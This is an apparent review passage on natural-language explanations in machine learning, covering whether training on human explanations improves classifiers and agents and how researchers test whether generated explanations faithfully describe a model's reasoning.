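Explanations might help more when a model has few examples, because many different rules then fit the labels. Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019), in *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, tested this with a network that learns a new category from between one and four pictures. The network turns each picture x into a list of numbers f(x) and averages the K lists for category n into a prototype:

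cₙ = (1/K) Σₖ f(xₖ)

It then assigns a new picture to the category with the most similar prototype. Mu and colleagues added a text generator that had to write a description of the category from its prototype, and trained the network on the sum

L = L_class + λ L_description

After training, they removed the generator. The network received no text about the new categories, so any improvement had to come from changes to f.

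In one test, the network was given four artificial scenes showing the same relation between two objects, such as a red shape above a square, and had to classify another scene as showing that relation or not. The other test used the CUB bird photographs, with 20 of Reed and colleagues' descriptions for each species. The network was given one picture of each of five new species and had to identify which of the five another picture showed.

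| Training | Artificial scenes | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures only | 60.59% | 57.97% |
| Descriptions used to shape the representation | 67.29% | 61.24% |
| Classification through a generated description | 66.60% | 53.96% |

The last row shows L3, an earlier method that resembles explain-then-predict. It writes a description of the new category and classifies pictures by comparing them with that description. On the birds, L3 did worse than using no language at all, probably because it had too few descriptions to learn to write accurate ones. Errors in its descriptions then caused classification errors. Mu and colleagues' network could benefit from learning to write descriptions without relying on them to classify pictures.

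Mu and colleagues also shuffled the descriptions between tasks. This hurt the network's performance on the artificial scenes, but on the birds the network did no worse than one trained on pictures alone. The texts in both tests described categories rather than giving reasons for a decision. They acknowledge that lists of attributes would probably bring similar gains, so the benefit comes from the content of the text, and phrasing it as a reason may add nothing.

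### Choosing between features that earn the same reward

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with reinforcement learning, so it learned from rewards for its actions. The agent moved around a simulated room with four objects and earned a reward for choosing the odd one out, such as the only green object. The objects also varied in shape, texture and size, but at least two objects shared every other property.

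During training, the agent also had to predict program-generated sentences. Some described the relevant properties of the object in front of it, and others explained why its choice was right or wrong. The agent never received these sentences as input and didn't need them after training. Agents trained to predict them solved the task more than 90% of the time. Without this training, agents learned only part of the task in a two-dimensional room and performed close to chance in a three-dimensional one.

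A second experiment isolated the effect of the sentences on what the agent learned. In training, the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the agent could not tell from the rewards which property mattered. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by colour, the easiest property to detect. Agents whose training sentences mentioned only shape chose by shape more than 85% of the time, and those trained with sentences about only colour or only texture chose by that property just as reliably. The rewards were identical in every case, so the sentences determined which rule the agent adopted.

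Lampinen and colleagues then gave the agent a "magic wand" that could change one property of an object. Only one property counted in each episode, and the agent had three trials to find out which one. A correct choice earned 1 point in these trials and 10 in a final trial without the wand. In the harder version, the objects came in matching pairs, so the agent had to change one object and then pick its former match, which was now unique. Agents learned to run these experiments only if they also learned to predict sentences such as "incorrect, the dimension is shape, and other objects are squares".

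The agent did not benefit from irrelevant sentences or from receiving the explanations as input. Training it to reconstruct its visual input was not enough either, although an image contains far more information than a sentence. These results match the controls in *VQA-E* and e-SNLI. But the program that wrote the explanations knew the rules of the task and always named the right property. People who explain a photograph or a sentence pair give less consistent guidance, and they may not know which features the model confuses.

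### Misleading cues

Real datasets also contain features that fit the labels by accident. Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) found in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues* that training models to explain their answers made them rely much less on these features. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) found in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that such training sometimes made models rely on them more.

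Ludan and colleagues created their own cues by selecting examples from a dataset with two labels. They chose 500 positive examples that all had some irrelevant feature, such as a verb in the present tense, and 500 negative examples that all lacked it. A model could get every training example right by checking for that feature. They trained GPT-3 on these examples to give either the label alone or the human explanation followed by the label. The test examples came from the original data, where the cue was of little use.

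| Dataset | No added cue: label only | No added cue: explanation first | Added cue: label only | Added cue: explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, entailment or not | 91.6% | 89.2% | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| CREAK, true or false claims | 84.2% | 85.0% | 69.1% | 79.1% |
| SBIC, offensive or harmless posts | 79.0% | 75.0% | 67.9% | 70.4% |
| ComVE, the more sensible of two sentences | 97.0% | 95.6% | 91.9% | 91.7% |

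On e-SNLI, the added cues lowered the label-only model's accuracy by 20 points and the explaining model's by only five. Explaining also reduced the correlation between the cue and the model's answers from 0.494 to 0.179. The gain was large only where the model would otherwise have relied heavily on the cue. Without an added cue, explanations lowered accuracy on three of the four datasets.

Lower-quality explanations still helped, though less. When Ludan and colleagues gave each training example an explanation from another example with the same label, they still got about a quarter of the gain. Explanations that GPT-3 wrote, starting from ten human ones, raised accuracy on e-SNLI by 10.1 points, compared with 13.1 for human explanations. In *Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI. Is this true?*, Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2023) likewise attribute better results on deliberately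 difficult inference problems to superficial cues having less effect.

Ross and colleagues studied cues that were already in the data, such as the giveaway words in SNLI's hypotheses. They trained more than 700 models and tested them on problems where relying on such cues gives the wrong answer. Some of these problems came from the ordinary test set, and others came from two specially written datasets. HANS tests whether models rely on surface features of sentence structure, and CAD contains sentences that people edited so that the correct label changed.

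With 1,000 training examples for natural language inference, explanations usually helped models based on BART and GPT-2. They raised the larger BART model's accuracy by 2.0 points from 73.8% on the hard test examples, and by 1.8 points on CAD. With more training data, the benefit tended to disappear or turn into a loss, although the larger BART model avoided most of the harm. Models based on T5 did worse on HANS with explanations at every training set size. Results on commonsense questions were less consistent, and most differences on the hard questions were about the size of the measurement uncertainty.

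The kind of explanation also mattered. On hard commonsense questions, training with explanations of why the right answer is right raised the larger BART model's accuracy by 2.2 points, while explanations of why the other answers are wrong lowered it by 3.7 points. Shuffling the explanations for natural language inference turned the gains on hard examples and CAD into losses, but Ludan and colleagues still found some benefit from mismatched explanations.

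| | Ross and colleagues | Ludan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading cue | Already in the data, with many exceptions | Added, and a perfect guide to the label |
| Order | Label, then explanation | Explanation, then label |
| Training examples | 1,000 to 100,000 for inference | 1,000 |
| Model size | 140 to 774 million parameters | Up to 175 billion parameters |

Ludan and colleagues' models write an explanation before they predict, so some of their gain may come from reasoning in words at the time of the prediction rather than from better representations.

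Otherwise, the two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found more benefit in larger models. In Ludan and colleagues' tests without an added cue, explanations lowered the smallest GPT-3 model's score by an average of 13.2 points and the largest model's by only 1.75. Ludan and colleagues suggest that small models struggle because every update has to improve both the label and the explanation. When they weakened one cue on e-SNLI, explanations helped only if the cue's correlation with the label was above about 0.8.

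### When an explanation adds information

Hase and Bansal offer a way to make sense of these results. Training looks for weights θ that fit the labels Y for the inputs X. If the explanations E are additional targets, the probability of a particular set of weights is

p(θ | X, Y, E) ∝ p(Y, E | X, θ) p(θ)

Explanations can improve the task model only if training on them changes which weights fit the data in a way that affects its label predictions. They won't do this if they contain only information that the model has already learned or could learn from the labels.

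One study used an artificial task to test whether explanations improve performance. Each input is a list of 20 numbers, and the label depends on which of two numbers occurs more often. The first two entries determine which numbers to count. For a list that begins with 962 and 1, the explanation (962, 80, 40, 17, 27) means the model should count 80 and 40. If the second entry were 2, it should count 17 and 27 instead. A model that could look up explanations from similar training examples scored above 95%, while models without explanations scored below 65%.

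The advantage depended on how hard the rule was to learn from labels. With enough examples for each opening number, a model could learn which numbers to count without explanations. Looking up explanations also did not improve results on e-SNLI or on two datasets about relations between people, places and things. Hase and Bansal suggest that each of these datasets fails to meet at least one of six conditions their method needs.

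This account fits the pattern in the other studies. When Ludan and colleagues made a cue match the label perfectly, the labels gave the model no reason to prefer the meaning of the text over the cue, so the explanations provided new information. If the labels and the cue are both evenly balanced, a correlation of 0.8 means that the cue is wrong for 10% of examples. A training set of 1,000 then contains 100 counterexamples, so the model can learn from the labels alone that the cue is unreliable. The rewards in Lampinen and colleagues' study were as ambiguous as the labels with a perfect cue. Four pictures of a new relation also fit many possible rules, far more than the 100,000 labelled pairs in Ross and colleagues' largest experiments.

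Even when explanations contain new information, learning to write them may not improve a model's label predictions, because the model can use a shortcut for the label and still write a correct explanation. Hase and Bansal found that explanations helped a model choose between correlated features only in a narrow set of situations. But their experiments supplied explanations as inputs, so they test the general account and not the effect of learning to write explanations. For agents, explanations helped as targets but failed as inputs. Lampinen and colleagues think this is because a network can ignore an input more easily than a target. In the number-counting task, however, a model that ignored the input would have lost information it needed for the answer.

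### Explanations in prompts

Recent studies often put explanations in the prompt or ask the model to write them. These experiments don't train the model, so they can't show whether learning to explain improves its representations. They show how text in the prompt and the response affects the model's answers.

In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) gave four language models six worked examples per prompt, with or without explanations. With explanations written by OpenAI's o3-mini, average accuracy rose from 58.7% to 81.4% at identifying sarcasm and from 67.1% to 91.6% on logical expressions. On e-SNLI, accuracy fell from 72.4% to 60.8% with o3-mini's explanations but was almost unchanged, at 72.6%, with human ones. The prompts with explanations also asked for an explanation in the response, so some of the gains may come from the models' own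 reasoning. On school mathematics, asking for step-by-step reasoning without any examples gave the best result, 80.9%.

The content of the examples still mattered. Average accuracy was 7.5 points lower when the examples had explanations from a different dataset than when they had their own explanations that had scored well on an automatic test of faithfulness.

Asking for an explanation can also make the task harder. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) had four vision-language models classify photographs after a few labelled examples. Average accuracy was 93.8% when the models gave only a label and 90.1% when they also had to justify it in description logic, a formal language for defining categories. Asking for a plain-language explanation instead made almost no difference on average. Most of the drop came from one small model,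 Qwen3 VL 8B, which fell from 95.1% to 83.0%. The other three lost less than one point on average, so the drop seems to come mainly from one model handling a difficult format badly.

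## Do explanations learned from people describe what the model did?

An explainer trained only on human sentences learns to predict what a person would write, so even a perfect one might not describe how the model chose its answer. Real explainers aren't perfect, so researchers have also tested how closely particular explanations match what the models did.

### The argument from equal information

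Suppose two bird classifiers share their hidden layers and differ only in the last layer. For each photograph, the shared layers compute h = (eye, water), where "eye" is 1 if the bird has a red eye and "water" is 1 if there is open water behind it. Classifier A's last layer uses only "eye", and classifier B's uses only "water". For a western grebe on a lake, h = (1, 1), and both classifiers output "western grebe".

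If we now train an explainer for each classifier on human sentences such as "it has a red eye", both explainers receive the same h and the same sentences. They therefore learn to write the same explanation, which is correct for classifier A but wrong for classifier B.

The argument also covers models with different hidden layers. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the explainer gives each sentence e the probability that a person would write it for an input with activation h, or p(e | h). The person saw the input x but not the model. If h contains enough information to reconstruct x, an ideal explainer that reads h can do exactly as well as one that reads x. For any two such models,

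p(e | h_A) = p(e | x) = p(e | h_B)

More human-written explanations or a larger explainer would only bring the text closer to what a person would write. For the text to describe what the classifier did, the training target has to depend on the classifier. Some researchers therefore reward explanations for agreeing with the classifier, or train on measurements of its behaviour.

Language models come close to meeting the argument's condition. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in decoder-only transformers, the kind that generates text from left to right, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. Some settings of the weights are exceptions, but a model that starts from random weights has zero probability of reaching one through ordinary training. The paper also reports billions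 of comparisons on six models, in which no two prompts had the same activations.

They also wrote a program that reconstructs a prompt exactly from one layer's activations at every position. It tries candidate words for the first position until one reproduces the observed activation, then does the same for the next position. Two language models can therefore keep all the information in a prompt and still use different parts of it to answer.

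### Why real explainers may depend on the model more

Many networks lose information, especially image classifiers that reduce a photograph to a short list of numbers. If h doesn't contain the colour of a grebe's eye, the explainer can't tell whether this bird's eye is red, so its text depends partly on what the classifier kept. But lost information can also make an explanation less faithful. If most training sentences about grebes mention a red eye, the explainer lowers its loss by mentioning one, even though the classifier can't have based its decision on a colour missing from h.

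Real explainers also have limited capacity. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that each set of activations has only one correct reconstruction, but that it is hard to compute efficiently. An explainer with limited training will probably learn to read whatever the task model represents most clearly, which may include the features that matter for its decision. But a bird classifier could represent the shape of a beak very clearly and still base its decision on the water in the image.

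The predicted label also connects the explanation to the classifier. If the grebe is standing on land, classifiers A and B may give different answers, and an explainer that receives the answer can write a different sentence for each. Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that explanations should depend on the predicted label, because a generator that reads only the input would write the same explanation whichever task the model had performed on it. But when A and B agree, the label can't distinguish them.

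Producing the label and the explanation with one network doesn't guarantee a link between them either. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that a large model could learn to label inputs and imitate human explanations without relying on shared information for the two. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular model does this.

### Noise and important words

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested 220-million-parameter T5 models that write the answer and explanation together. In one test, they added random noise to the numbers that represent each input word. If the answers changed while the explanations stayed good, or the reverse, the two could not be strongly connected. They measured an explanation's quality by how much it helped another model find the correct answer.

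On the three-choice version of CoS-E, answers and explanations both held up until the noise variance reached about 15, and broke down by about 20. At 15, the model still answered "have fun" to the question about eating a hamburger with friends and gave a sensible reason. At 20, its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". This is weak evidence that the answers and explanations are connected, because noise that strong ruins the question, and two unrelated models might well fail at a similar point.

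The other test used gradients to estimate how much each input word affected the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues hid the most influential 10%, 20% or 30% of words, retrained the model and compared the damage with the effect of hiding random words. Hiding words that mattered for the answer also harmed the explanations more than hiding random words did, and hiding words that mattered for the explanation harmed the answers.

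This test can detect an explanation unrelated to the parts of the input that led to the answer, but it can't show that an explanation describes their role correctly. A model that predicts "contradiction" from the word "sleeping" alone, then explains that nobody can dig and sleep at once, would pass because both outputs depend on "sleeping". Wiegreffe and colleagues say that both tests check conditions that are necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

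### Predicting the output without being told it

An explanation that describes a model's reasoning should help an observer predict the model's output, a property called simulatability. One measure of it is how much more often the observer predicts the output correctly with the explanation than without it, but an explanation can score well by stating that output. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a score, LAS, that limits this effect.

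Their observer is another T5 model, trained to predict the task model's output ŷ from the input x, the explanation e or both. An explanation "leaks" if the observer can predict the output from the explanation alone. Hase and colleagues separate leaking explanations from the rest, compute the gain in each group and average the two gains:

gain = accuracy(ŷ | x, e) − accuracy(ŷ | x)

LAS = ½ (gain for leaking explanations + gain for the others)

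Suppose a model answers ten questions, and eight of its explanations restate the answer. The observer predicts four of those eight answers from the questions alone and all eight with the explanations. The other two explanations are misleading, and the observer predicts one of the two answers without them and neither with them. Overall accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, but LAS is zero because it averages the gains in the two groups, which are +0.5 where the explanations restate the answer and −0.5 where they don't.

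The table shows their results in percentage points.

| Source of explanations | Observer's accuracy, e-SNLI | LAS, e-SNLI | Observer's accuracy, CoS-E | LAS, CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4% | 4.3 | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| One network, explains without the answer | 93.7% | −15.8 | 81.1% | −7.1 |
| One network, explains its answer | 99.97% | 4.3 | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| Separate networks, one explanation per input | 93.9% | 0.6 | 82.2% | 3.8 |
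| Separate networks, one explanation per possible answer | 99.8% | 6.7 | 88.5% | 10.3 |

On CoS-E, explanations from the single network that explains its answer gave the observer the highest accuracy, but their LAS was below zero. Explanations written without the answer had the lowest LAS on both datasets because those that didn't leak the answer tended to mislead the observer. The best system came close to the human scores, although its 95% interval on e-SNLI is wide (6.7 ± 4.5).

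LAS reduces the influence of leaks but doesn't remove it. In the worked example, the eight restated answers still contribute a gain of 0.5, and the score falls only because the other group counts equally. The automatic observer is also an imperfect substitute for a person. When three of the researchers played its role for 600 examples, the rank correlation between their scores and the observer's was 0.53 for leaks and 0.29 for the gain on individual examples. Crowd workers' ratings didn't follow LAS at all, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

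A more basic limit is that simulatability measures whether an observer can predict the model's output, not whether they know why the model gave it. Telling an observer that a bird has a red eye would help them predict "western grebe" for classifier B as well as for classifier A, as long as the grebes in the test photographs are on water.

### Searching for contradictions

A model that gives contradictory reasons must be doing something wrong. In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) searched for such contradictions in the e-SNLI model that generates an explanation and then predicts the label from that explanation alone.

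For each explanation, a program generated statements that contradict it, either by deleting "not" or by moving the content into a template for another label, turning "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" into "Eat implies sleep". A second network, trained to produce a hypothesis from a premise and an explanation, then generated a hypothesis that might lead the original model to give the contradictory statement as its explanation. The researchers ran the original model on this hypothesis and counted a success only if the new explanation exactly matched one of the program's statements.

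In one case, the premise is that a man is snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model predicted entailment and wrote "Snowboarding is done outside." For "The guy is outside", it predicted contradiction and wrote "Snowboarding is not done outside."

The search began with 9,824 sentence pairs and produced 540 distinct contradictions. Camburu and colleagues checked 100 of these by hand and estimated that about 443 of the 540 involved realistic hypotheses, a success rate of 4.5% of the starting pairs. Because the search required an exact match, it could miss many contradictions that were worded differently.

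A contradiction between two explanations doesn't prove that either is unfaithful. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Is there an animal in the image?" because there is a dog, then "no" to "Can you see a Husky in the image?" because there is no dog. It may have detected the dog while processing one question and missed it while processing the other. Both explanations would then describe its processing correctly, and the error would be in the processing. The snowboarding model's explanation seems especially likely to be faithful, since its label network sees only the explanation, so the false statement that people don't snowboard outside probably did lead to the wrong label.

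Consistency proves little too. Classifier B's explainer could correctly mention a red eye for every grebe without ever contradicting itself.

### Inserting a reason and checking for it

Explanations are hard to check because researchers usually don't know why a model gave its answer. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) created a reason themselves by inserting words into an input until the prediction changed. They then checked whether the new explanation mentioned any of those words.

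For example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model predicted "neutral". Inserting "blue" before "suit" changed the prediction to "contradiction", but the model's explanation was "A man is not a tall person," which doesn't mention the inserted word.

Atanasova and colleagues trained a network to propose insertions and also tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs. They tested four kinds of T5 system, with joint or separate training and with or without the answer as an input to the explainer. The table gives the range across the four systems with both sources of insertions combined.

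| Dataset | Inputs where an insertion changed the prediction | Share of those with an explanation that omitted it | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| ComVE | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

No design was consistently the most faithful. Joint training did not reliably reduce the number of omissions, so these results do not clearly support the claim that a network that both predicts and explains should give explanations closer to its reasoning.

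The test covers only predictions that an insertion changed, so the percentages aren't overall rates of unfaithfulness. A longer search would find more such predictions. An inserted word can also act indirectly, by changing how the model uses the rest of the sentence, and the explanation might then be right to cite something else. Atanasova and colleagues expect this to be rare but didn't measure how often it happens.

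They also tested whether the reasons in an explanation are enough to produce the same prediction. Many e-SNLI explanations follow templates, so a program can turn their parts back into a premise and a hypothesis. One explanation for a neutral pair was "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The program turned this into the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat". The model now predicted entailment and explained that one rephrases the other.

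The program rebuilt 39–45% of the e-SNLI inputs. The prediction changed for about a fifth of these, or 8–10% of the whole test set. For ComVE, where the task is to find the sentence that violates common sense, the researchers replaced the sensible sentence with the explanation. This changed the prediction for 23–40% of inputs, depending on the system.

A changed prediction can come from the loss of context or from the odd wording of the new input. An explanation can also pass the test without describing what the model did. For example, if an explanation says that a woman who is digging cannot be sleeping, the rebuilt hypothesis still contains the word "sleeping", so a model that relies on this word alone would predict "contradiction" again.

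### Counting how much the answer moved

A model can always pass the insertion test by repeating its entire input as the explanation, since that will include the inserted word. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points this out, and also that the test counts a word as important only if inserting it changes the prediction. A word that raises a label's probability from 49% to 51% can therefore count, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% may not.

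They instead measured the total shift in the probabilities of all the labels, where P is the distribution before the insertion and Q the one after it:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(label) − Q(label)|

If the probabilities of entailment, neutral and contradiction change from (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the shift is ½ (0 + 0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7. The score, called CCT, is the correlation between these shifts and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word.

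Suppose four inserted words shift the probabilities by 0.7, 0.6, 0.1 and 0. If the explanations mention only the two words with large effects, the correlation between mentions and shifts is 0.99. If they instead mention only the words with shifts of 0.7 and 0.1, it falls to 0.16. A model that repeats everything mentions all four, so its explanations don't show which words mattered.

Siegel and colleagues tested Llama 2 models with 20 human explanations in the prompt. These results are for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, when it answered before explaining.

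| Dataset | Prediction-changing insertions the explanation omitted | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA, commonsense questions with long explanations | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA scores best on the original test and worst on the new one. Its explanations often repeat large parts of the question, so they mention inserted words whether or not those words had any effect.

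The correlation of 0.411 on e-SNLI is evidence that the explanations carry some information about what affected the model. But imitation of people could produce part of this correlation. In one example, where the hypothesis was that the horses are scrawny, the researchers changed "horses" to "joyous horses". The model's probabilities shifted by 0.7, and its explanation was that the horses are joyous "so they are not scrawny". A person trying to justify that answer would probably mention "joyous" too. The best evidence would come from words that affect the model but people consider irrelevant, and random insertions only sometimes produce such words.

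The test also ignores what an explanation says about a word. An illogical explanation passes if it contains the right word, and a good one fails if it uses a synonym. According to Siegel and colleagues, *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) makes the broader criticism that many such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other.

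### Editing the evidence out of a photograph

Image-editing models make a similar test possible for pictures. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, let the model's own explanation determine what to change. Their method, EDCT, has four steps:

1. The vision-language model answers a question about an image and explains its answer.
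2. A language model picks out the visual features that the explanation cites.
3. An image editor changes one of these features and leaves the rest of the scene alone.
4. The vision-language model answers and explains again, and another language model judges whether both outputs fit the edit.

An edit scores 1 if both the new answer and the new explanation fit, and 0 otherwise. On 120 image–question pairs, the five models' average scores ranged from 0.435 for Llama 3.2 Vision 11B to 0.674 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Gemini's score fell to 0.555 when a different language model chose the features and judged the outputs. That drop is larger than the gaps between several of the models.

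*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) turned the method into a benchmark, EDCT-Bench, with 300 image–question pairs about everyday scenes, driving and the positions of objects in space. A program checks that each edit changes more than 10% of the target region and less than 30% of the rest of the picture. The scoring no longer treats every cited feature as essential. If a model identifies a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, removing the headlights shouldn't change the answer, but the new explanation has to stop citing them.

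| Model | Answer fits the first edit | Explanation fits the first edit | Both fit, averaged over up to two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| GLM-4.6V-106B | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

For every model, the explanations fit less often than the answers did, so some models updated the answer but kept citing evidence that was gone. The automatic scores seem fairly reliable. Two people agreed on 88 of 100 edits, and the automatic judgement matched theirs on 83 of those 88. None of the six models is from 2026, so the scores don't describe the newest systems.

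In one failure, a model identified a racket and cited its strings as the reason. After the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and cited the strings again. This explanation was wrong about the edited picture, but it could still be faithful. If the model missed the edit and processed the picture as if the strings were there, it may have based its answer on them. EDCT can't distinguish this case from one where the explanation had nothing to do with the answer.

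A model could also pass by recognising the edited scene correctly and writing a good justification for it, regardless of what led to its answer. Ding and colleagues therefore treat a failure as evidence of a problem, but a pass as showing only that no problem was detected.

They also tried the edited pictures as training data, using 48 driving images and asking how many axles a vehicle has. Before training, Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly for 69.0% of the originals but only 34.5% of the edited versions. Its loss was about four times as high on the edited versions, which left more for training to correct. After fine-tuning, its attention maps appeared more concentrated on the axles. But the training answers were numbers without explanations, and they didn't measure whether fine-tuning made later explanations more faithful.

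### Models with the same answer and different reasons

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, evaluated tests of faithfulness using pairs of models much like classifiers A and B. They edited a language model's knowledge in two ways, so that one version treats Rihanna as a researcher and the other treats her as a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. For the first version, a good test should score "she is a researcher" higher than "she is a lawyer". Zaman and Srivastava measured the fraction of cases in which each test ranked the explanations correctly, which would be about 0.5 for random scores.

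The test with randomly inserted words scored 0.000 on all four tasks, and simulatability without the adjustment for leaks scored at most 0.077. Both tests give explanations coarse scores, so the two explanations usually tie, and a tie counts as a failure. The low figures therefore mostly reflect ties, not cases where the wrong explanation scored higher.

The tests did better with finer measurements. One test of chain-of-thought reasoning replaces the written steps with dots and checks whether the answer changes. When the researchers measured the change in probability instead, the test's score on fact-checking questions rose from 0.008 to 0.824 for one model. This supports Siegel and colleagues' use of probabilities. But no test beat 0.5 by a statistically significant margin on every task, and none did with either model on questions that need several steps of reasoning.

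Some of these failures may come from the edits. For most experiments, Zaman and Srivastava put the new fact in the prompt instead of changing the model's weights, and a model can fail to adopt it. In more than half of cases on the analogy task, the edited model assigned a lower probability to the explanation that should have matched it than to the other one.

### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

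Jacovi and Goldberg expected researchers to keep finding unfaithful explanations. An explanation is much simpler than the computation it describes, so it must leave something out, and for some inputs the omission will matter. A determined search can therefore find a counterexample to any method, so rejecting methods over a single counterexample would rule out all of them.

They propose measuring whether explanations are faithful enough for a particular use. One way is to compare models and tasks, since a method might give faithful explanations for film reviews but not for question answering. Another is to identify the inputs whose explanations can be trusted. Suppose a bird classifier relies on the eye in close-ups and on the water when the bird is far away. Explanations that cite the eye would be faithful for close-ups, so a user who knew this could trust them there.

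Current tests don't yet provide such a scale. The omission rate in Atanasova and colleagues' test depends on how many insertions they try, and EDCT scores depend on the judge. The two scores for ECQA support opposite conclusions. Sun concludes that no single measure is enough for all tasks and applications. The results are most useful for comparing systems given the same test with the same settings.

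### What a justification is good for

A justification can be useful even if it doesn't describe what the model did. A birdwatcher who reads that a western grebe has a red eye can check the eye in the photograph. A red eye gives the label some support, however the classifier chose it, and a brown one is a reason to doubt it.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe an extreme case in which the explanation highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights don't reflect the model's reasoning, but users would make better decisions because they would trust the model more when it was right. They use the example to warn against treating better decisions as evidence of faithfulness. The example also shows that an unfaithful explanation can be useful.

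Someone who wants to check the model instead of its answer needs explanations that are faithful to what the model did. Siegel and colleagues hope that people could scan such explanations for signs of racial bias, deception or attempts to gain power. An explainer that imitates ordinary human reasons is poorly suited to this, because its training sentences contain few examples of a model's undesirable reasons. For classifier B, "it has a red eye" can help a birdwatcher confirm the species of a grebe on a lake, but the developer can't tell from it that the classifier may fail when the same bird is on land.

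## Can the training tie an explanation to the classifier it explains?

An explainer trained only on people's sentences is not penalized for citing a grebe's red eye when the classifier relied on the water. Two recent systems add training targets that depend on the classifier. *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) passes the explainer's output to a copy of the classifier's last layers, which has to reach the same prediction as the classifier. *WeNLEX*, from March 2026, turns each explanation of a chest X-ray back into an image, which has to affect the classifier the same way as the original X-ray. Both systems also use human-written sentences to keep the text readable, though WeNLEX needs only five per diagnosis.

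### Reading the prediction back from GPT-2's output

CAuSE (Causal Abstraction under Simulated Explanations) explains classifiers whose input is an image with text, such as a meme. These classifiers have an encoder, which combines the image and text into one activation h, and a head, a small network that turns h into a probability for each label. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues freeze both parts.

The explainer is GPT-2. A small network converts h into the form of a word's representation, which GPT-2 receives as its first token. GPT-2 then learns to reproduce human-written explanations with the usual word-by-word loss. The researchers leave out the explanations for examples the classifier got wrong, because those explanations support a different label from the one it predicted.

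At each position, GPT-2 computes a score (a logit) for every word in its vocabulary. CAuSE adds up each word's scores over all positions, and another small network compresses the totals into a list as long as h. A second head, with the same structure as the classifier's, predicts the label from this list.

One loss compares the two heads' predictions, P and Q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

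D(P, Q) = Σ P(label) ln [P(label) / Q(label)]

In the paper's toy example, the classifier assigns probabilities of 0.10, 0.82 and 0.08 to three labels, while the second head assigns them 0.20, 0.65 and 0.15. With natural logarithms, the terms of the loss are −0.0693, 0.1905 and −0.0503, which sum to about 0.071. The paper reports 0.0307 because it uses base-10 logarithms.

Two heads can make the same predictions for different reasons. The two grebe classifiers share h = (eye, water), but one uses only eye and the other only water. If every grebe in the training photographs has h = (1, 1) and every other bird has h = (0, 0), the two classifiers give identical answers on those photographs.

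An interchange intervention can distinguish these heads. It records a neuron's value for one input, then runs the network on another input with that neuron held at the recorded value. Replacing another bird's eye value with a grebe's changes that bird's list to (1, 0). The head that uses the eye now outputs "grebe", and the head that uses the water doesn't.

CAuSE performs such swaps on a random 20% of the neurons in both heads at each training step. In the toy example, one neuron's recorded value is 0.67 in the classifier's head and 0.37 in the second head. With these values held fixed, the heads predict (0.56, 0.24, 0.20) and (0.36, 0.33, 0.31) for the other input. The divergence between the two predictions is about 0.083 nats, or 0.0361 in the paper's base-10 units.

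The full loss also includes the difference between the two heads' weights, W₁ and W₂:

L = L_words + L_prediction + L_swap + ‖W₁ − W₂‖

After training, the user receives only GPT-2's sentence. The second head plays no further part.

### A theorem about the logits

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues offer a proof that the trained explainer is a "causal abstraction" of the classifier, meaning that matching changes inside the two systems lead to matching outputs. The proof assumes that the heads have become identical and that the encoder never gives two inputs the same h. It also relies on a lemma that everything between h and the second head, including GPT-2, returns h unchanged.

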